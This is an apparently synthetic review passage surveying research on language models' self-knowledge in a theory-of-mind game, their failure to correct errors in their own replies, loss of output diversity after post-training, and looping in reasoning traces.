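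When the models answered without a reasoning trace, extra events had small and inconsistent effects, while extra changes in belief lowered scores on some of the tasks about other players. Ackerman suggests that the models hold beliefs in something like a limited working memory. These results make it less likely that the newest models succeed by matching the stories to familiar phrases, since extra events would probably disrupt such matching too.

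The drop may have another explanation. To make B's belief false and then true again, someone has to move the object that B will have to name, so a model that tracked only the object, and not B's belief, might also do worse on the longer sequence.

Models with a reasoning trace also did worse when beliefs changed more often. Unlike the other models, they did worse with extra events too, because a longer story gave their reasoning more chances to become confused. Neither kind of load affected their Self Knowledge scores. Ackerman cautiously infers that they may solve the Self Knowledge task by asking B whenever their player ends up outside, rather than by tracking their own knowledge through the story.

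### Telling the model who knows what

A model could score low on Self Knowledge because it did not recognise that its player lacked information, or because it recognised this but did not see that it should ask. To separate these possibilities, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and kept the rules, the actions and their costs the same. For example, the list might state that B knows what the box contains, or that B believes it contains an apple.

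The seven more capable models' average score on Self Knowledge without a reasoning trace rose from 53.2% to 91.9%. Six of the seven reached 100%, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60% to 43.3%. Most of these models could therefore choose the right action once they had the list. Their scores on the two tasks about B's knowledge and beliefs also rose, in most cases to nearly 100%. Scores on Teammate vs Opponent improved less consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 68% to 71%, so information about who believed what was not enough for the model to deal correctly with opponents.

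The list helped the weakest models much less. Seven of them averaged 39.3% on Self Knowledge with the stories and 48.9% with the list. Six showed no consistent improvement across the tasks. The exception was Kimi K2, which rose from 53.3% to 80.8% on Self Knowledge and improved on every other task. All seven correctly answered nearly every question about what the containers actually held. Two models fell far below chance on some tasks, apparently because they mistook the list for an answer key. A model evidently needs some general ability to get from knowing that B is wrong about the bag to deciding to spend half a point telling B.

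But the list did more than summarise the story. If the model's player had left the room, the list gave what the container held when the player left and added, "Things can happen while you are out of the room." The rules imply this, but the stories leave it out at the point where it matters, so the reminder may explain some of the improvement on Self Knowledge.

### Asking the question in words

Ackerman also used the same stories with a direct question instead of a choice of action. The models had to answer yes or no to "Do you know for certain what the box currently contains?" (or whichever container the story used) and to the same question about B. He left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it did not keep to one-word answers.

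The more capable models averaged 95.0% on questions about B's knowledge and 61.5% on questions about their own. The correct answer about themselves was "yes" half the time. If they got all of those right, they correctly answered that they did not know in only about 23% of the cases in which their player had left. They usually answered that they were certain about a container that other players could have emptied.

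The weakest models did better than the capable ones on this question. They averaged 73.8% on their own knowledge and 86.4% on B's, even though they had scored below 50% on both tasks when they had to act. GPT-4o showed the same gap with Mary and the mouldy chips. The capable models' problem with Self Knowledge looks different, because they usually failed to recognise their player's ignorance, and most acted correctly once someone pointed it out.

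GPT-4o mini had a more basic problem. In stories where B was wrong about what the container held, Ackerman asked the model what B believed, and it answered correctly only 16% of the time. Every wrong answer named what was really in the container, the same mistake three-year-olds make about Sally.

### When passing is a good bet

There is a problem with how the game scores Self Knowledge, because asking B is not always the better bet. Suppose the model's player saw an apple go into the box and then left, and let *p* be the probability that the apple is still there. If the player passes and answers "apple", the team can expect *p* points. If the player asks B, who knows the answer and wants to help, the team gets one point for the right answer minus half a point for asking:

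expected points from Pass = *p*

expected points from Ask = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Asking is better only if *p* is below 0.5. A player who thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody touched the box should pass, even though she knows she can't be sure. Ackerman counts passing in this case as a failure of self-knowledge. He chose the point values arbitrarily, and the rules don't give the probability that someone will move an object.

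At least some models reasoned this way. In the trace where DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the first person and still passed, it repeatedly noted that someone might have taken the brick from the bag after it left. It worked out that passing would earn a full point if the brick was still there and that asking would earn half a point. It then decided that the brick was probably still there and gambled on passing, even though it had acknowledged that it didn't know.

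Asking the models in words whether they know is a good check for deliberate gambling, because the answer earns no points and "for certain" sets a high standard. A model that passes because the apple is probably still there should say that it does not know for certain. The capable models mostly said they did know, so deliberate gambling can explain only a minority of their passes. The results with the list also support this, since six of the seven models always asked when they should have, even though asking still lost them half a point. That evidence is weaker because the reminder that things can happen may also have lowered their estimate of *p*.

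A wrong answer to the direct question could still come from misunderstanding the story. In ordinary fiction, if nobody mentions that the apple moved, it did not move. A model that reads the game this way would be wrongly certain about the box because it had overlooked a rule, even if it could represent its own ignorance well enough. In the trace where it wrote as "you", DeepSeek-R1 recalled the rule about undescribed events and then dismissed it because the story mentioned no change.

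The human players did not often make this mistake, but they had some advantages. They went through all 26 stories, so they could learn how often objects moved after someone left, while the models received each story on its own. They also came from a community where many people would recognise a theory-of-mind test and guess what the experimenter wanted.

A version of the game that deducted 0.05 points for asking would remove most of the doubt about gambling, because passing would then be the better choice only for a player who was more than 95% sure.

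### Whether the gap is about the self

The comparison between the model's own player and the others is not quite even. When B has a false belief, the model reads that B left and that D then swapped the apple for a stapler. When the model's own player has outdated information, the story doesn't mention a swap, so the model has to infer from the rules and from other players staying behind that one could have happened. Models may therefore be bad at reasoning about events that the text leaves out, regardless of which player missed them. The same limitation applies to the yes-or-no questions, because they use the same stories.

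A fairer comparison would send both the model's player and B out of the room while C and D stay, and then ask whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If models wrongly say that B knows, they have trouble accounting for events that are not described. If they recognise B's ignorance but not their own, the trouble is specific to judging their own knowledge. The better results with first-person traces weakly favour the second possibility. Ackerman also cites research suggesting that children do not become similarly aware of their own ignorance until after the age of six, later than they usually pass the Sally and Anne test. This makes it more plausible that judging one's own knowledge is a separate difficulty, at least in people.

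Even if the gap is real, it concerns one particular kind of self-knowledge. The model judges what player A knows about a box, which anyone can work out from the rules and story without privileged access to the network's internals. A model could therefore fail the task and still have some internal signal of how likely its answer to a factual question is to be wrong.

All of these results come from one game by one researcher, Ackerman, who presents them as preliminary. Other experiments that give the model an active role do not test the same thing. In *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* (2026), a persuader has to win someone over to one of three policy proposals by choosing what information to reveal, so success depends on what the other person knows and wants. In the word game that Rocca and colleagues designed, the instructions tell players what they don't know.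 It is still unknown whether models would also overlook their own ignorance in a different game where nobody points it out and asking carries almost no penalty.

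## Errors that a model corrects in others' text but not in its own

Ackerman's game could not fully separate ignorance about oneself from ignorance about others, because the stories described the two differently. Arithmetic errors allow a closer comparison, because an experimenter can put the same wrong sum in the user's message or in the model's own reply and see whether the model corrects it in both places.

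### Asking a model to check its work

The simplest test of self-correction is to ask a model a question and then ask it to review its answer, without hinting whether the answer was right. In 2024 Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often changed right answers to wrong ones in this test. The same year, Gladys Tyen and colleagues found that models struggled to find the mistake in a faulty chain of reasoning but could fix it if told where it was. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reviews both results and reports much better ones for reasoning models. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 located the first mistake 44% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 located it 91% of the time.

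Li's *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the error and correcting it. A model that doesn't know enough mathematics can fail at any of these steps.

### The same error in two places

Tsui designed the experiment in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) to rule out the possibility that models leave their own errors uncorrected because they don't know the right answer. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui prefills the model's reply with "The answer is 3." In his example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without a correction.

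Tsui used three sets of errors. The easiest has 286 questions, such as which letter comes after A. Another has 1,313 school word problems, for which GPT-4.1 wrote solutions each containing one deliberate mistake, such as a misread question or a wrong calculation. The hardest has 448 mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model really made, though not necessarily the model being tested.

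He then compared how often each model reached the right final answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in the model's reply) / *P*(correct | error in the user's message)

On the word problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 97.4% of the errors in the user's message but 65.5% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 32.8% (1 − 0.655/0.974). The blind spot was 57.2% on the trivial questions and averaged 41.4% over the three sets.

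The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when the two success rates are fairly close. On the hardest set, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recovered from 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own. The difference is 16 percentage points, but the blind spot is 88.9%.

Across fourteen open models that answered without a reasoning trace, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Their average success rates were as follows, including a condition in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error:

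| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%.

The two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as in who seems to have made it. When the error is in the model's own reply, "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply, so the model may end its turn there. When the error is in the user's message, the model writes a new reply, in which it could solve the problem correctly without noticing the user's mistake. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of the error's position in the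 conversation.

### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words contains any information about the error or how to fix it, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. Tsui concludes that nothing in the ordinary condition triggered this ability.

"Wait" also keeps the reply from ending, and in ordinary writing it often comes before a change of mind. It may therefore make a correction likely to follow whether or not the model had detected the error. Every reply in the test contained an error, so it was always right to reconsider. The test didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, as happened when Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers.

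Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. People who write demonstrations for assistants usually submit a polished answer, not one with a mistake and a correction. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. The median example contained none in four collections for ordinary assistants and 170 in OpenThoughts3, which consists of text from reasoning models.

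To test this explanation, he trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections. Its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, and its success rate in correcting errors in its own replies to the word problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably hadn't just learned more mathematics. A small part of the reduction in the blind spot came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, since the blind spot is measured relative to that success rate, which fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems.

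Tsui also changed the internal states of two small models directly. He measured the average difference between a model's state after an error in its own reply and after the same error in a user's message, then shifted the first state towards the second. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's success on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" also helped the models but hardly moved their states in this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

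### Giving the error a different label

Conversational roles also mattered in an experiment by Chen, Su and colleagues (*The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026). They inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they repeated the claim in a user's message, in the output of a calculator or in a block labelled as memory. They used only problems on which the model had not corrected the claim unprompted.

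Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 86.7% of 30 problems when it also appeared as a memory. Repetition alone was not enough to explain this difference, because repeating the claim inside the reasoning, as a control, raised the rejection rate by only 6.7 percentage points. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors also had little effect.

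However, Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections. The models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the mistake, and changing the label did not significantly affect their final answers. The researchers suggest that models have not learned to single out and reject a statement in their own reasoning. That would explain why a model doesn't reject an error in its own text, but not why so many models in Tsui's experiment also ended with the wrong answer.

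Chen and colleagues also argue that the role matters, not the word "Wait", because a user's message containing only the claim worked about as well as one that began with "Wait". But Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own reply, and the result for user messages doesn't show that the word is unimportant there.

### A mathematical explanation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot from how a model generates text. They propose that a mistake shifts the model's internal numbers, and that later steps can amplify the shift until the model gives the wrong continuation at least as high a probability as the right one.

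They write *h*ₜ for the internal numbers at step *t* and assume that each step adds an update to the previous numbers:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, earlier tokens)

They also assume that the update is differentiable, that a small change at each step has a bounded effect, and that one direction of growth dominates. A small initial shift *δ* then becomes approximately *Fδ*, where *F* is the product of the effects of all the steps. The spectral radius of *F*, written *ρ*, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and *F* scales a shift in the dominant direction by this factor. Such a shift grows by 30% if *ρ* is 1.3 and shrinks by 20% if *ρ* is 0.8.

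From these assumptions, Petrova and Vejsiu derive that a model has a blind spot exactly when *ρ* is at least 1. They argue that an error in the user's message is easier to detect because it enters as a fixed token, not as a shift in the internal numbers. They also derive a condition for words such as "Wait". If *κ* is the relative size of the change that the word causes, it triggers correction when

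*κ* > (1 − *ρ*) / (1 + *ρ*)

The reported estimates of *ρ* fit the general pattern. Llama 3 8B had a *ρ* of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2%, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a *ρ* of 0.74 and a blind spot of 7.4%.

The derivation has serious problems. In Tsui's experiment, the error enters as tokens in both conditions, so the proposed difference between them does not exist. The additive updates in a standard language model run from layer to layer within a forward pass, not from one token to the next as the equation assumes. Even if the effect of an error faded over time, the model might have ignored the error without detecting it.

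The condition for "Wait" doesn't work either. With a *ρ* of 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, so any word would pass, even one with no effect. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when *ρ* is 1 or more, but those are the values at which they say the blind spot occurs. To account for Tsui's result, they use a *ρ* of 0.95, for which their theorem predicts no blind spot. Their proof also shows that *κ* must be below the threshold, then concludes that it must be above it. The reported relationship between *ρ* and the blind spot may deserve an independent check, but the theory does not explain why a model would miss its own errors.

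### Mistakes the model really made

An inserted error may be one that the model would never make, and the model may detect that it is unlike its own writing. Tsui inserted errors because he wanted mistakes that the models could correct, but he also collected mistakes that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these mistakes in a user's message, the same models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and question set.

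These are mistakes that a model could correct but hadn't, so they are some evidence of a blind spot outside the artificial test. But the share is small. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the inserted errors in word problems when they came from the user, but from only 9.9% of its own errors on a collection that included olympiad problems. Excluding the two hardest parts of that collection raised the figure only to 12.4%. Tsui treats these shares as a lower bound, since it is unclear why the models failed to correct the rest. However, some of the successes may come just from having a second attempt at the question.

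Models probably correct fewer of their own errors than of others' because they make mistakes where their knowledge is weak, and the same weakness makes those mistakes hard to recognise. This would also fit a surprising result from Li, summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones. Li suggests that the stronger models' errors are deeper and harder to fix.

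*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares inserted and natural errors in reasoning traces. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues inserted simple mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into traces for school word problems. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family corrected fewer than 6% of these in the trace. In 55–78% of cases, the trace remained wrong but the model gave the right final answer.

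When no error was inserted, models gave the right answer after a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of problems. This figure is low partly because most traces were correct. The model with the 1.9% rate reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its traces, so it recovered from about one in nine of those, still much less often than with inserted errors.

For natural errors, a missing trigger may not be the main problem. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a small Qwen model's internal activations whether its solution was wrong. Given a right and a wrong solution, the classifier gave the wrong one a higher error score about 95% of the time. The model's stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

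Asking the model to try again lowered its accuracy from 60% to 57%. Even when Yuan and colleagues asked for another attempt only after wrong answers, accuracy rose by one percentage point. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. The network contained information about likely errors, but asking the model to retry after a wrong answer corrected few of them. On new problems, the classifier was less accurate for the other models they tested, and some of its success may come from recognising difficult questions.

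### Reasoning models

Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces even corrected slightly more of the word-problem errors in its own reply (91.6%) than in the user's message (88.9%). Qwen3-32B can run with or without a reasoning trace. Without one, it recovered from an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own reply across the three sets, which rose to 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait". With reasoning, it recovered from 89.4%.

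Expressions of doubt seem to help reasoning models recover from disruptions to their reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues inserted false facts, wrong steps and unrelated text into the traces of nine open reasoning models, and the models still usually reached the right answer. Paraphrasing a trace kept its content but made phrases such as "let me check" less common, and it lowered accuracy. The test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so it provides little evidence about errors at the limit of their ability.

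According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), 22–35% of reasoning models' self-corrections came from suspicion without explicit evidence of an error. Many of these suspicions were false alarms, but they give a model a chance to catch errors that are not yet evident in the text.

The reasoning models that Tsui, von Recum and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier. A literature search up to October 2026 found no measurement of the blind spot in a reasoning model released in 2026. Tsui notes that most companies do not let outsiders prefill a model's reply, which is one obstacle to measuring it. Outsiders could still repeat his check on natural errors, because it only requires showing a model its own mistake in a user's message.

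## Output collapse: the same answer every time, and loops within one answer

Post-training made some models much better at correcting their own errors, but it also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Ten requests for a lighthouse story will usually produce less varied stories from a post-trained model than from its base model. Karouzos and colleagues traced this loss of variety in Olmo 3, whose developers published its training data and a copy of the model from each stage of post-training.

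### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

The study compared 13 versions of the model, all with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. One was the base model. The other twelve came from it by three routes:

- Think models write a reasoning trace before they answer. There are three, one for each stage of training: demonstrations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct models go through the same three stages with different data and answer directly.
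- RL-Zero models, of which there are six, skip the demonstrations and preference pairs and go straight to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included school mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ. For each set of 16 replies, Karouzos and colleagues counted distinct words and phrases, measured how far apart the replies were in meaning, and checked how often one reply contradicted another. They also estimated how many different replies the 16 amounted to, from 1 if all the replies are the same to 16 if they have nothing in common.

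The table shows how much diversity of meaning the models lost or regained at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety at the first stage, when they learned from demonstrations by only two other models. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources and lost much more than the Think models during preference training. Preference training can therefore remove a lot of variety or very little, depending on the data and on how much variety is left. Both sets of models ended with about a third of the base model's variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when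 variety disappears, but not how much remains.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though. The first Instruct model started from the first Think model, not from the base model, and regained some of the variety that the Think model had lost. The developers had also removed the reasoning traces from its demonstrations and added examples of using software tools. A cleaner test would train two copies of the base model on the same prompts and change only how many models wrote the answers.

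Most of the loss was in meaning rather than wording. The Think model's stories scored 0.80 for distinct words and phrases, up from the base model's 0.23, but the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The 16 stories amounted to about 2.6 different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. They still contradicted one another in their details, roughly as if the keeper had a different name in each story but the storm always came on the same night.

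Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning first narrowed the answers. When they replaced the reasoning trace with an empty block, the Think models became less accurate, by 18% on school word problems and 32% on geometry, but on nearly every task their answers were no more varied, with stories a small exception. The loss of variety therefore seems to be in the model's learned weights rather than in the format of its replies.

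This conclusion covers only final answers, because the researchers removed the reasoning traces before measuring. Sixteen identical answers could have come from sixteen different lines of reasoning. The study also tested only one family of small models, at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0.

### Fewer mistakes and fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. If a base model gives eight right answers to a sum and eight different wrong ones, a model that is always right will look much less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again among correct replies only. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it had come from removing errors. In mathematics, 57–64% remained. On formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words, 83% remained.

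Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer helps less when the model's correct answers are less varied. On school word problems, voting in this way improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and the final Think model's by 0.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, as it was already right 93% of the time. But of two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, the one with more varied correct answers gained 15% from voting and the other gained 7%. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, voting made the models less accurate, because their most common answer tended to be the misconception.

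For someone who wants only one story, giving up variety for quality is probably worthwhile. A language model acting as judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge did not prefer their stories to the base model's.

### A preference for familiar text

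A model trained on similar demonstrations can be expected to give similar answers. It is less obvious why preference training should narrow a model's answers, since people can like many different stories. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. This fits psychologists' findings that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily read statements as more truthful.

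They measure how typical a reply is by its probability under the base model, which learned from a very large amount of ordinary text. Let π₀(*y*) be that probability for a reply *y*, and let *q*(*y*) be the reply's true quality. The raters' scores then follow

*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*)

where α is the strength of the bias. Preference training looks for a new model π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

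average of *r*(*y*) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets how heavily a difference counts. The best solution has a well-known form:

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Putting the biased reward into this formula produces an extra factor of exp(α log π₀(*y*)/β), which equals π₀(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The result is

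π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^γ × exp(*q*(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

γ is 1 when there is no bias, and replies of equal quality then keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive bias raises γ above 1, which makes the replies that were already common more common and the others rarer.

Suppose there are three equally good endings to the lighthouse story and α is twice β, so that γ is 3:

| Ending | Base probability | Cubed | After training |
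|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper saves a ship | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| The keeper leaves the island | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| The lamp goes out | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The last column shows each cubed probability divided by the sum of the cubes, 0.160. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to one third, but on whole replies instead of single tokens. A slight preference among raters for the more familiar of two equally good endings is enough to produce this effect, even if no rater thinks that saving the ship is a better ending.

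*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of replies that people scored separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the replies to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to have higher helpfulness scores. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

This is reasonable evidence for a bias, but not for a large one. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more predictable and more helpful than another equally correct reply. The estimates also use log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If raters respond to typicality per token, the exponent for a reply of *n* tokens is 1 + α/(*n*β). With α at 0.57, β at 0.1 and a reply of 100 tokens, the exponent is about 1.06, which would hardly change the three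 endings.

Typicality bias also can't directly explain why the Think models lost so much variety before they had seen any preference pairs. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, offer a simpler explanation for that stage. A large model seems to learn the narrow range of its demonstrations along with their quality. The researchers had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", used another model to label features such as genre and location, and measured variety as the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. The more closely a model matched its demonstrations, the less variety it had, and adding more demonstrations made this worse.

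The lighthouse story resembles a real case. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### When a common answer earns more practice

Reinforcement learning could make answers more alike even if the rewards contained no preference for familiar text. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the usual goal of this kind of training, which is to maximise the expected reward:

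*J* = Σ *p*(*o*) *r*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o*) is the probability that the model produces outcome *o*, and *r*(*o*) is the reward for that outcome. Training makes an outcome more likely if its reward is above the current average. But the model learns only from outcomes it produces, so training boosts a common good outcome more often than an equally good rare one.

Sinha and colleagues work this out for an idealised case with a fixed set of outcomes and no chance variation in training. If *a* is an outcome's reward minus the current average, the balance between two outcomes *i* and *j* changes at the rate

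d/d*t* log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A and B are both right and get a reward of 1, while C is wrong and gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so *a* is 0.2 for both A and B. The rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so A's lead over B grows although they are equally good, and it keeps growing as A becomes more common.

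Their equation doesn't support their further claim that collapse is inevitable even when all rewards are equal. If every outcome earns the same reward, *a* is zero for all of them and nothing changes. In the example, A gains on B only because the wrong answer, C, keeps the average reward below 1, so the drift slows as C becomes rare.

Developers often add the same penalty for moving away from the base model as in the typicality derivation. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the distribution that training aims for can itself be concentrated on one kind of high-reward answer. The formula is exponential in reward, so with β at 0.1, if one reply earns half a point more than another, the ratio of their probabilities is about 148 times what it was in the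 base model.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the model produces that outcome. If 12 of 16 replies give answer A and four give B, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each A and 4 for each B. They tried this in a simple grid game with four equally good destinations. Ordinary training mostly settled on one destination, while training with the adjusted rewards reached all four.

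The results from Olmo 3 give the theory only partial support. The RL-Zero models learned from rewards alone, with no penalty for diverging from the base model, and still kept 93% of its diversity. However, they may not have changed much, since they solved between 50% and 61% of the school word problems, compared with 56% for the base model. The Instruct model shows the predicted effect more clearly, as its reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the same problems.

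### A million poems

Measuring how often a model returns to the same material when the subject changes takes more than a few replies to one prompt. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write about 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects, from prompts worded in many ways. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. One of OpenAI's open models used "quiet" in 66%, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

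Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words, but most of the models' rhymes appeared only rarely. The most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs accounted for 31–50% of its rhymes, compared with about 12% in a collection of published poems by people. That comparison is rough, because the collection has only 1,442 poems, and the top 1% of a small collection is not equivalent to the top 1% of a huge one. Matthews and Hamilton also tested only models with post-training, so their results don't show which stage of training made the poems repetitive.

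### Asking for five jokes at once

The long tail of unused rhymes suggests that post-training makes unusual answers rare without removing them. If so, a different prompt might bring some of them back. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, they got the same pun each time, about a coffee that got mugged. When they instead asked for five jokes with the probability of each, the jokes were all different.

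Verbalized sampling asks the model for a distribution of replies instead of a single reply. The proposed explanation is that a request for one joke will most likely get the joke the model produces most often, while a request for a distribution of jokes will most likely get a varied list. In creative writing, the method produced replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

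The probabilities in verbalized sampling may add little to the variety of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with many answers, a list of up to 50 from GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the answers without probabilities and 84.3% with them. A small Llama model covered 88.6% without them and 89.8% with them. Springer and colleagues also found that writing several stories in one reply increased variety, though not to the base model's level.

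Karouzos and colleagues say that changing how a model generates its replies can't repair the loss on its own. They base this on the finding that removing the reasoning trace didn't help, which is little evidence about prompts that ask for a list. The results are consistent if post-training has made a few answers very likely when the model gives one at a time, but a prompt that asks for several can still produce many others.

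### Reasoning in circles

A model can also repeat itself within a single reply. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test made up of 700 problems of seven kinds that often cause this. Three kinds involve long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are path planning, logical paradoxes, puzzles about people who lie or tell the truth, and the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. The instructions required the models to write out every step.

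The researchers distinguished numerical loops, in which a model repeats a string of digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences of reasoning. The table lists some of the models and the share of problems on which each one looped.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | No reasoning trace | 17.9% | 0% |
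| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Base models got stuck repeating digits about as often as the other models, so post-training is not the main cause of numerical loops. Statement loops were mostly a problem for open reasoning models. They were much rarer outside LoopBench, and most models had few or no loops on difficult math competition problems. A higher temperature made loops less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

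In statement loops, the meaning starts to repeat before the words do. Duan and colleagues showed this by averaging a model's internal activations over each sentence and sorting the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. The model's sentences began to cycle through the same few groups some time before it repeated a sentence word for word. For example, a model stuck on a logic puzzle might write "Maybe the guard is lying", then "But what if the guard isn't truthful?", and then "Wait, the guard could be a liar", rewording the same idea without making progress.

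These loops often started when a model couldn't solve the problem but kept trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the repetition, and the model gave more weight to earlier uses of them. Tsui found that adding "Wait" after an error helped models correct it, but the same reconsidering may cause loops when a model has no better approach to try. Duan and colleagues treat the build-up of these words as a cause of looping, though a stuck model would probably write them anyway. A stronger test would be to remove them and check whether the loop still forms.

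Once word-for-word repetition began, the entropy of the next token dropped almost to zero. Entropy can also depend on who wrote the text a model is reading, but this drop came partway through the model's own reply. The model's internal activations became nearly the same from one repetition to the next.

Duan and colleagues used the internal numbers to predict statement loops. They trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score *x* for how much it resembled a loop, and then kept a running total:

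*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

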